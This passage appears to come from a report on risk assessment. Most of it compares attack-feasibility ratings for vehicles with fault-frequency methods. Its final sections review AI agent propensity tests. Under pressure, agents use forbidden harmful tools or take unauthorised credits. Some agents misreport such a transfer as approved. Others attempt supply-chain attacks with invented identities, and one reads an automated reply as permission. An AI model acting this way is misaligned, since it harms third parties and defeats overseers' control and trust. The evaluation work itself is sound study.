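The window of opportunity alone can add as many as 10 points, enough to move the electromagnetic attack's feasibility from high to low. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, writing in 2022 from a supplier's perspective, found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often did not reflect reality. Greiner and colleagues singled out the window of opportunity because analysts understood it in very different ways, and they proposed modified scales.

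One reason may be that the factor combines several things. In the version that *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies* describes, a window is "easy" if the attacker needs access for no more than a day and to no more than ten targets, and "difficult" if the attacker needs more than a month and more than a hundred targets. An analyst has to decide how to rate an attack that takes five minutes but requires getting into a locked car, or one that takes a year on a part bought from a scrapyard. Breier and Hou treat the scrapyard case as unlimited access.

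Kamtam and colleagues object that the factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. They replace the analyst's judgement with a simulation, which could make ratings more consistent, but someone would still have to decide which attackers to simulate.

### No term for motive or the number of attempts

None of the five factors covers whether anyone wants to put out a stranger's headlamps, how many people will try, or how often. CVSS and the attack-vector mapping don't cover these either.

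The number of tries a single attacker needs affects the rating only through the time they take. In a 2018 attack that Breier and Hou describe, researchers copied the software of an instrument cluster by disturbing its power supply about 300,000 times. Because this took around three days, the 300,000 attempts count for one point.

The omission follows from the assumption that a capable attacker is already willing and will take the easiest path. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example therefore uses the highest feasibility among them:

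φ(t) = max φ(P)

Here φ(t) is the feasibility of the threat scenario and φ(P) that of each path P leading to it. Breier and Hou add a rule for which paths an analyst can set aside. A path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no more demanding on any of the five factors. While the dominating path remains available, the other cannot raise the risk. For example, an attacker with laboratory equipment can extract a secret key by measuring a chip's power consumption, but testing for that attack has little point while an open port exposes the same key.

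Leaving out motive is practical because a manufacturer can make an attack harder but has little influence over who wants to try it, and motives may change during the life of a car. The drawback is that an attack nobody would gain from gets the same rating as an equally easy one that thieves would pay for. Unger and colleagues avoid calling feasibility a probability because nobody can compute it statistically.

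Marques and colleagues tried a rating that includes an estimate of how likely an attack is. They took the estimate from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and combined it with the skill required. For the forged headlamp message, the risk value was 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They attribute the difference to how they calculated feasibility. But the severity they took from the catalogue was also one grade below the top, and with the top grade their matrix would have given 4. The example is therefore little evidence of what a likelihood term would change.

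Earlier methods did consider motives, though mainly for finding threats. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies* names several methods for this purpose, including EVITA and TVRA, which the standards body ETSI developed for telecommunications. EVITA starts from what an attacker might want:

- to harm the driver or passengers
- to gain a reputation as a hacker
- to make money
- to gain a personal advantage, such as a run of green lights
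- to obtain information about the manufacturer
- to damage the economy
- to commit mass terrorism

Analysts identify the attacks that would serve these goals and rate the effort each would take, using the same five factors. The attacker's motive does not affect the feasibility rating, so a driver who forges traffic messages to clear the road ahead would get the same rating as a terrorist who forges the same messages to cause a pile-up. EVITA also lets the analyst grade how well a driver could still avert the harm, much as a safety engineer grades controllability.

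HEAVENS, another predecessor, also has no term for motive, and it omits elapsed time. It scores expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3 each. Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the attack-potential method over all 256 combinations of these four factors and found the same rating in 189. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated the missing elapsed time from the other four factors, so the two methods would tend to agree.

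A railway standard, CLC/TS 50701, separates motivation from likelihood especially clearly. According to Unger and colleagues, its analysts document the motivations behind each threat but leave them out of the likelihood calculation, which is exposure plus vulnerability minus one. Exposure here means how easily an attacker can get access and does not refer to driving situations.

Motive can still influence a TARA under the current automotive standard through the analysts' choice of which attackers to consider. Dantas and colleagues point out that an amateur, a criminal and a government agent lead to different threat scenarios. Breier and Hou warn that analysts easily overlook the car's owner, who may want to defeat a speed limiter or wind back the odometer.

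### Setting a target for feasibility

The ratings so far describe how hard a component is to attack. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) defines targeted attack feasibility (TAF) as the feasibility rating expected after the manufacturer has applied cybersecurity controls. Breier and Hou treat TAF as a target for resistance, such as a feasibility of "low or below".

To reduce the feasibility of the cellular headlamp attack to "low", protections would have to raise its score from 13 to at least 20. Dantas and colleagues propose a firewall between the gateway and the headlamp system. If getting past it took confidential instead of restricted knowledge (7 points instead of 3) and specialised instead of standard equipment (4 instead of 0), the total would be 21. Feasibility would then be low, and the risk value for a major impact would fall from 4 to 2. Testing would be needed to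 establish whether the firewall is that hard to get past.

TAF appears in the same document as cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how rigorous the security work has to be, much as an ASIL does for safety. The draft GlobalPlatform describes has three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced), down from four in ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer could use an assurance level to specify how thoroughly to test the firewall, and a TAF to specify how hard the firewall should be to get past. The TAF was only informative in that draft, so it would impose no requirement.

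ISO/SAE PAS 8475 is behind schedule. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) gave an expected publication date of the first quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, still listed the document as a draft in July (*Road vehicles*, 2026), and Breier and Hou described it as "under publication" in October.

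## Can fault frequency and attack feasibility be put on one scale?

A defence against attackers can introduce a fault of its own. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, give the example of a firewall that may block a safety-relevant message the car needs. A firewall in front of the headlamps could stop a forged "off" command, but it could also block a genuine "on" command. To decide whether to fit it, an engineer has to know whether the attacks it prevents outweigh the faults it adds.

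Both procedures grade injury the same way, because a TARA takes its safety impact from ISO 26262's severity classes. They grade likelihood differently. Dantas and Nigam list headlamps that go out during night driving as an ASIL C hazard, and headlamps that drop to dipped beam for no reason as ASIL A. The corresponding attacks in the security standard's example have risk values of 4 and 2. The order is the same, but neither standard makes ASIL C equivalent to a risk value of 4. The ASIL C rating depends partly on how much people drive in the dark, while the risk value of 4 depends partly on how much work it takes to forge a message.

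### From effort to frequency

To convert effort into frequency, an analyst would have to know how many people try an attack and how often they succeed:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × share that succeed

Attacks that take less effort tend to be tried more often and to succeed more often, but you can't tell from the feasibility grade how much more. Suppose two attacks both have medium feasibility and succeed one time in ten. Thieves try one of them 2,000 times a year because it opens expensive cars, and pranksters try the other 20 times a year. The thieves succeed 200 times a year and the pranksters twice.

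Even if past attacks were used to work out a conversion between attack feasibility and fault frequency, it would go out of date. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) points out that attackers need less specialist knowledge of cars now that manufacturers use common technologies such as Ethernet. This change makes attacks easier but doesn't make chips fail more often.

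### An attacker who picks the moment

The mismatch is greatest for hazards that depend on a rare situation. Suppose a brief headlamp failure is dangerous only on a certain kind of unlit bend, where cars spend 1 per cent of their driving time. The failure rate is 100 FIT, or one failure in ten million hours. A million cars driving 400 hours a year each will have 40 such failures a year. Only 1 per cent of these, or two every five years, will happen on such a bend.

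Now suppose that 40 attackers a year can each switch off the headlamps of one car and track its position through the navigation unit. Each waits for a bend before sending the command. This causes 40 dangerous events a year instead of 0.4, because the 1 per cent would apply only if the attackers didn't know where the car was.

Waiting for a bend makes the attack little harder. If the car takes 36 seconds to drive through a bend, it meets one about once per hour of driving. If bends come at random at that rate, the chance of meeting at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is 63 per cent after one hour and 99 per cent after five. At 400 hours of driving a year, five hours take less than five days, which adds at most one point for elapsed time on the attack-potential scale.

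A situation that arises once in ten years gives better protection, because an attacker would have to keep access to the car for years. An analyst who counts that wait would add 19 points. But some attackers can create the situation. If the attack requires a car to brake sharply just ahead, an accomplice can drive that car.

An attacker's patience also affects how often attacks succeed. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the chance changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the attacker waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the attacker waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A random fault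 could occur on any day, so its average chance would be 50 per cent. The target is equally well defended in all three cases, so the success rate of attacks cannot depend on the target alone.

### Methods that rate faults and attacks together

Several methods assess faults and attacks with one procedure. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a "security-aware" hazard and risk analysis that extends the HARA to security. Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds security to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists the ways a part can fail and what would follow. FMEA conventionally multiplies ranks for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A newly discovered vulnerability has no record of occurrences, so a table covering both faults and attacks needs some other evidence for the frequency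 rank.

*Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies* (Hollerer, 2022) estimates the likelihood of an attack mostly from measures of difficulty. It uses CVSS scores, the security levels of the industrial standard IEC 62443, and the attackers' skill and resources. It also uses the safety integrity level (SIL) of the components the attack would affect, as defined in IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard. The SIL indicates how much depends on a component. Likelihood therefore still reflects the effort an attack requires, and safety enters the assessment mainly through what is at stake.

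RISKEE, a tool from Krisper and colleagues at Graz University of Technology, is based on attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. The group used probability distributions instead of the other methods' grades because doing arithmetic with grades can lead to errors. They intended RISKEE to cover safety and security together, and in 2021 they were still gathering evidence that its mathematics was correct.

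### Why ranks can put risks in the wrong order

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. A four-step scale ranks the size of the car's leak 2 and that of the plane's 4. A second scale ranks frequency from 1 (yearly) to 4 (daily), which gives the car 3 and the plane 1:

| | Size | Frequency | Product | Sum | Litres a year |
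|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| Plane | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 200 |

Multiplying the ranks makes the car look worse, and adding them makes the car and the plane look equal, although the plane leaks nearly eight times as much. (Krisper gives the car's total as 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26 litres a year.) Ranks record only an order, so a rank of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a rank of 2. In this example, the top class begins at 10 litres and has no upper limit.

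Adding ranks works if every step on every scale stands for the same multiple. If each step means ten times as much, adding the ranks multiplies the quantities, since 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. Krisper describes the three ISO 26262 scales as logarithmic, which may explain why adding their grades often gives sensible results. But the steps are only roughly equal. A situation that takes up 11 per cent of driving time and one that takes up all of it are both graded E4, while a drop from 11 to 9 per cent lowers the grade to E3.

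Each point for attack potential doesn't represent a fixed multiple of effort. Going from a month to six months adds 13 points for elapsed time, and going beyond six months adds two more. If an engineer added an exposure grade to a feasibility grade, the total would combine the logarithm of a share of driving time with a score for effort, so one more point would have no definite meaning.

A matrix can also do worse than ranking risks at random when severe harms are less likely than mild ones, according to a finding by Cox that Krisper cites. Suppose analysts score harm and likelihood from 0 to 1, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. They call a risk "medium" if either score is above 0.5, and "low" otherwise. A risk with a harm of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is medium, and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A risk with 0.375 for both is low, but its expected harm is about 0.14. In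 this example, every low risk has a higher expected harm than every medium one. Attacks may well show a similar pattern, because severe damage often takes more work to cause.

Defenders of matrices value their simplicity, especially where data are scarce. A matrix can also be good enough for separating extremes if everything in its top class is riskier than everything in its bottom class. Krisper answers that little evidence shows matrices improve decisions, and would rather have analysts estimate a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates how often losses exceed a given size.

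Unlike ranks, such ranges put faults and attacks on one scale, because both are expressed as dangerous events per year. For the headlamps, a safety engineer might estimate 0.2 to 0.6 dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and a security analyst might estimate 0 to 50 dangerous attacks. The attack range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack.

### Can anyone put a probability on an adversary?

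Risk analysts have argued about this most sharply over terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) based its national assessment of bioterrorism risk, due by January 2006, on probabilistic risk analysis, which grew out of work on engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. A National Research Council committee objected that terrorists observe defences and adapt to them. It wanted DHS to derive the probabilities from models of the terrorists' decisions.

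Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of estimated probabilities. They start from a common formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if attempted, and C is the loss if it succeeds. They accept that P(A) is the hardest to estimate, but argue that describing it only in words is worse than giving a number. In 1951, US intelligence called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The official responsible meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, his co-authors meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and the State Department understood the phrase to mean much lower odds than he did. A number would have exposed the disagreement, though it would not have made any of the estimates right.

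Ezell and colleagues suggest that experts compare attacks when they can't give an absolute probability. For example, experts could judge whether a bomb with radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than an improvised nuclear device by considering how difficult each would be. This is close to how a TARA uses feasibility in place of likelihood.

Brown and Cox object to this step. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by difficulty, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the two they consider most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two they consider least likely, because they may fail. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he knew it. Another attacker, unsure what will work, chooses the attack ranked most likely. Even a random ranking would then predict his attack correctly.

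Both examples require an attacker who can see the analysis, and a manufacturer can keep a TARA confidential, but Brown and Cox also give an example in which secrecy doesn't help. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one plan's target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either.

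On these figures the attacker should choose B, and the defender should protect B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. If so, he carries out B with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise falls back on A. If he can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, he attacks A with a probability of 0.3 and B with a probability of 0.42. Their figures give these expected deaths:

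| What the attacker can find out | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here, the best choice by that standard is to protect both targets lightly, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. But if the attacker can find out nothing, this choice doubles the expected deaths.

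The example is good evidence against assuming that the attacker knows only what the defender knows. It is weaker evidence against using probabilities at all, because every figure in the table depends on a probability for each of the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox grant that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn. They object to experts who supply a single number without doing so.

Ezell and colleagues had already answered the point about adaptation by proposing to estimate the probabilities for the present defences and re-estimate them whenever the defences change. In their view, all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and those for terrorism are not fundamentally different from those for machines. But they concede that it is almost impossible to tell whether a terrorist has noticed a new defence, and suggest showing decision-makers the old estimate alongside the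 new one.

Records of past attacks don't settle the matter either. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B 11 per cent, so A looks like the weak point. The picture reverses when skilled and unskilled attackers are counted separately:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
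| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |

B succeeds about twice as often as A for both groups. It looks safer only because skilled attackers have mostly used A. If the defender strengthens A and the skilled attackers switch to B, they will succeed more often. The 91 per cent for skilled attackers comes from only 11 attempts, but the reversal would remain even if the true rate were considerably lower.

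Ezell replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that such toy examples don't show that the alternative would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. As evidence on that question, they cite Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement, which they read as finding that forecasts of what states and combatants would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Those forecasts concerned political events rather than attacks on particular targets, so the finding is more a reason for distrust than a measure of the error.

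Much of this dispute depends on how rare the attacks are. A single terrorist group may strike only once, and the outcome then depends on which plan it chooses. Car thefts are common enough that an insurer can forecast next year's total from past counts, without knowing what any one thief is thinking. The forecast becomes unreliable when a new method spreads or a manufacturer changes the locks. Attacks that disable the brakes or headlamps of a moving car are much more like terrorism, because there is no long record from which to calculate a rate.

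### Deriving the probability from the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a way to estimate P(A) without asking an expert for it directly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a framework that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. The analyst works out what the attacker would do if the attacker's aims and beliefs were known, then accounts for uncertainty about them.

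In the simplest version, the defender chooses a defence d, and the attacker sees it and chooses an action a. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected utility, which the analyst can't calculate exactly. So the analyst assigns probability distributions to the attacker's values and beliefs, and the probability of an action is the probability that it turns out to be the attacker's best:

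P(a | d) = P(a gives the attacker the highest expected utility, given d)

Suppose a thief is considering stealing a car worth G to him. The theft would succeed with probability s, and the effort and risk of punishment would cost him K whether it succeeded or not. He tries if s × G is greater than K. The manufacturer knows that s is 0.5 and K is €4,000, but considers all values of G from zero to €20,000 equally likely. The thief tries if G is above €8,000, so the manufacturer puts the probability of an attempt at 60 per cent. If 1,000 such thieves each consider stealing one car, the manufacturer can expect 600 attempts and 300 thefts.

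A better lock halves s to 0.25. The thief then tries only if G is above €16,000, which has a probability of 20 per cent, so the expected number of thefts falls to 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 50. An analyst who left the probability of an attempt at 60 per cent would have predicted 150 thefts, because they would have ignored the thieves whom the lock deters. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) makes the general point that when an intelligent adversary can observe the defender's actions, the probability of an event has to depend on those actions.

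This comes close to providing the missing conversion between attack feasibility and fault frequency. Effort is part of K, and the result is a frequency that an engineer could compare with a fault rate. But the conversion depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If the manufacturer believed that G was at most €10,000, the probability of an attempt with the old lock would be 20 per cent instead of 60, although the attack would be just as feasible.

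ARA takes only the defender's view, so it doesn't need conventional game theory's assumption that each side knows the other's position and knows that this knowledge is shared. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) criticise that assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) reports that a basic game with n players requires n − 1 probability distributions under ARA and n × (n − 1) in a game-theoretic treatment of the same uncertainty. With five players, that is 4 instead of 20.

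The analyst still has to assume something about how the attacker thinks. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015) lets the analyst weigh several possibilities, including attackers who guard against their worst outcome and those who reason only a few steps ahead about what the other side expects. Researchers have modelled terrorists, insiders and hackers in this way, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2013) advises a ship owner on piracy off Somalia by modelling how the pirates would decide. Such a model makes its assumptions easy to inspect, but only the pirates' later behaviour can show whether they act as it predicts.

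Brown and Cox's objection applies here too, because the analyst may not know what the attacker has found out. ARA can treat that as one more uncertainty. In the example with plans A and B, an analyst who considers the three cases equally likely would protect both targets lightly, as robust optimisation recommends. An analyst who is 80 per cent sure that the attacker can find out nothing, and gives the other two cases 10 per cent each, would protect B heavily, which gives about 100,000 expected deaths instead of 125,000. The choice between the methods depends on whether the analyst has good grounds for that 80 per cent. The analyst's probabilities also leave out any attack that nobody on the defender's side has thought of.

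An analyst could try the same derivation for the update agent. The analyst knows the agent's task but not how much weight it gives to a blocked brake check, so any probability derived from the agent's aims would rest on a guess about that weight. However, a tester can present the agent with the same blocked check a thousand times and count how often it makes each choice. Nobody can run that test on a pirate deciding whether to attack a ship.

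## What do tests show about agents choosing harmful means?

A propensity test measures how often an agent takes a harmful route that would finish its task when a harmless course is also open. For the update agent, this is the share of runs in which it switches off a blocked brake check.

A capability test doesn't let the agent choose between harmful and harmless means. The tester assigns a difficult task and records whether the agent succeeds. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, told agents to take control of the research systems of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A network misconfiguration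 made the task easier than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the agents were told to break in, the scores don't show how often they would break in without orders.

### When the safe tool keeps failing

*PropensityBench* consists of 979 scenarios from cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation" (agents copying themselves or acquiring resources). In each scenario the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, and its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The researchers rigged the safe tool to always return an error, so the agent could finish the task only by causing harm. They told the agent that the error came from the system behind the tool.

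If the agent didn't, it received up to 12 messages, each more pressing than the last and many from more senior people. The pressure took six forms, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. Combining every scenario with every form of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent called the harmful tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the test with harmless-sounding names for the harmful tools. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tools and the warnings about them stayed the same.

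These are the scores for five of the 12 models, in per cent:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Each figure is a mean of three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, so the same scenarios give nearly the same score when repeated. The standard deviation doesn't measure how much the score would change with other scenarios, and the score varies a great deal between subjects. Under full pressure, o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 4 per cent of the biosecurity tasks and 31 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

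When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results.

Pressure may explain less of the rise than the table suggests, because an agent that receives 12 more messages also gets 12 more chances to do harm. An agent with a constant 3.7 per cent chance after every message would reach

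1 − (1 − 0.037)¹³ ≈ 39 per cent

over the first instruction and the 12 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 78 per cent, so the later messages, or the repeated failures, must have made the harmful tool more attractive to it. For o3 the same sum gives 25 per cent, well above the 10.5 per cent it actually reached. Its harmful calls were probably concentrated in a few scenarios, with little risk in the rest however often the messages came.

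The test is also harsh because it sent the next message even when an agent declared that it was giving up. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels and still ended with a score of 46 per cent. A real operator might well have accepted the first refusal.

### When the work is ordinary

Earlier tests often used dramatic stories. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models in fictional companies faced threats such as being replaced, and some used extortion or leaked information. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead gave agents routine office work, with little in the prompt to push them towards a shortcut.

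In one of their seven tasks, a team is running out of credits for its cloud services. The agent is allowed to scale the services down or request an extension. It also has a tool that can take credits from another team, though doing so normally requires approval from the finance department. The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the files and services, so the count didn't depend on the agent's own account of what it had done.

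The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 4.2 to 6.3 per cent. Each version accounts for 210 runs (some of the counts below follow from the differences that the researchers report):

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but someone is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
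| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the agent's existence is at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Eighteen of the 86 cases come from the two versions that allowed the shortcut, so it would be odd to call them harmful choices. Excluding those versions leaves 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4 per cent, which hardly changes the overall rate.

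Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. This fits the agents' records, which show that they usually tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when it failed. In the two versions that allowed the shortcut, agents took it more often when it helped with the task, which suggests that they took it for that reason. If they had merely been careless about which tools they used, they should have taken a useless shortcut about as often.

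High stakes made no difference here, which seems to conflict with *PropensityBench*. But the official route was open in every high-stakes version, so an agent under pressure could still do the job properly, whereas the safe route in *PropensityBench* never worked. Pressure may matter mainly when an agent has no permitted way to finish. One sentence about critical stakes is also much milder than a dozen increasingly urgent messages.

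Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 57 of their 336 combined runs (17 per cent), compared with 29 of 1,344 (2.2 per cent) for the other eight models. The gap is 14.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 to 26.6 after allowing for the small number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. When the official route was blocked and they were 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department could reconcile them later.

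To look for ways to reduce the rate, the researchers reran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three remedies reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for recording an obstacle, whose use counted as completing the task. With the tool, 14 runs ended in an acceptable report. Eighteen runs are too few to compare the remedies, but all three seem to help, and none requires a different model.

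Even an automatic count makes some mistakes. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other AI models review the 86 cases, the records supported the finding of a shortcut in 83. In two of the other three, the detector had apparently mistaken a command to read a file for an attempt to change it. The agents' own reports would probably be less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

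### When the internet is real

Neither benchmark let agents act on real people's systems. In July 2026 AISI ran a capability test that did, and it became an unplanned propensity test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the models live internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block hacking.

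In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other models took none in their 44 runs.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. A Mythos 5 agent submitted such code to a public project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

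The 21 per cent figure is a weak basis for estimating a general rate. One agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits, much as it might if the official route were blocked.

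How much the agents were breaking rules is debatable. OpenAI states that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But AISI had not told them to avoid acting on the open internet or deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. The programmer Simon Willison finds the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the agents' access to the open internet and the missing classifiers. The faulty prompts don't explain everything, though, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. Permission to attack a simulated network also doesn't imply that an agent may deceive a stranger who maintains free software.

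### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published by AISI on 28 September 2026, describes a test of the model before its public release. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time it simulated the whole environment. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Astra wrote malicious code for a piece of third-party software, built trust with harmless contributions and posted support from invented people until the reviewer approved the code.

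Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs. Astra's and Sol's percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, but also larger numbers. With 48 runs each, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. The difference would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but its size would be quite uncertain.

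AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, which weakens the objection that it had misunderstood vague limits.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The attack still counts as a harmful choice under the definition used so far, because the reply didn't mention any harmful means. But the 29.2 per cent depends on that reply. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of Astra's attacks, but not Sol's, because Sol never asked. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

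### Was Astra more willing or just more able?

The percentages count completed attacks, so they combine willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts completed

If Astra completed every attack it attempted, it made an attempt in 29.2 per cent of runs. The whole gap between them would then come from skill if Sol tried just as often but succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts. But if Sol completed 85 per cent of its attempts, it tried in only 7.4 per cent of runs, and most of the gap would come from Sol being less willing to attack.

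Other tests of the two models' skills support both readings. Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, which takes hours of connected steps, while Sol always failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports much smaller differences on shorter tasks. Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting weaknesses and Sol 85 per cent, and the two were almost equal at avoiding detection. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, like Zero Energy, but it relies more on fake identities and persuasion than on breaking through strong defences.

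AISI states that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which is the best evidence that the models also differed in willingness. These activities included creating fake identities and arguing against accurate security reviews, both of which an agent can do without completing an attack. A count of each model's attempts would be much better evidence of willingness than a count of its successes.

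More capable models do not seem to be generally more willing to choose harmful means. In a July 2026 study of cheating, AISI used an AI monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests. Every model attempted some, but the rate of attempts showed no clear trend with capability. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. In *PropensityBench*, the correlation between a model's score and its rating for general ability was only about 0.1.

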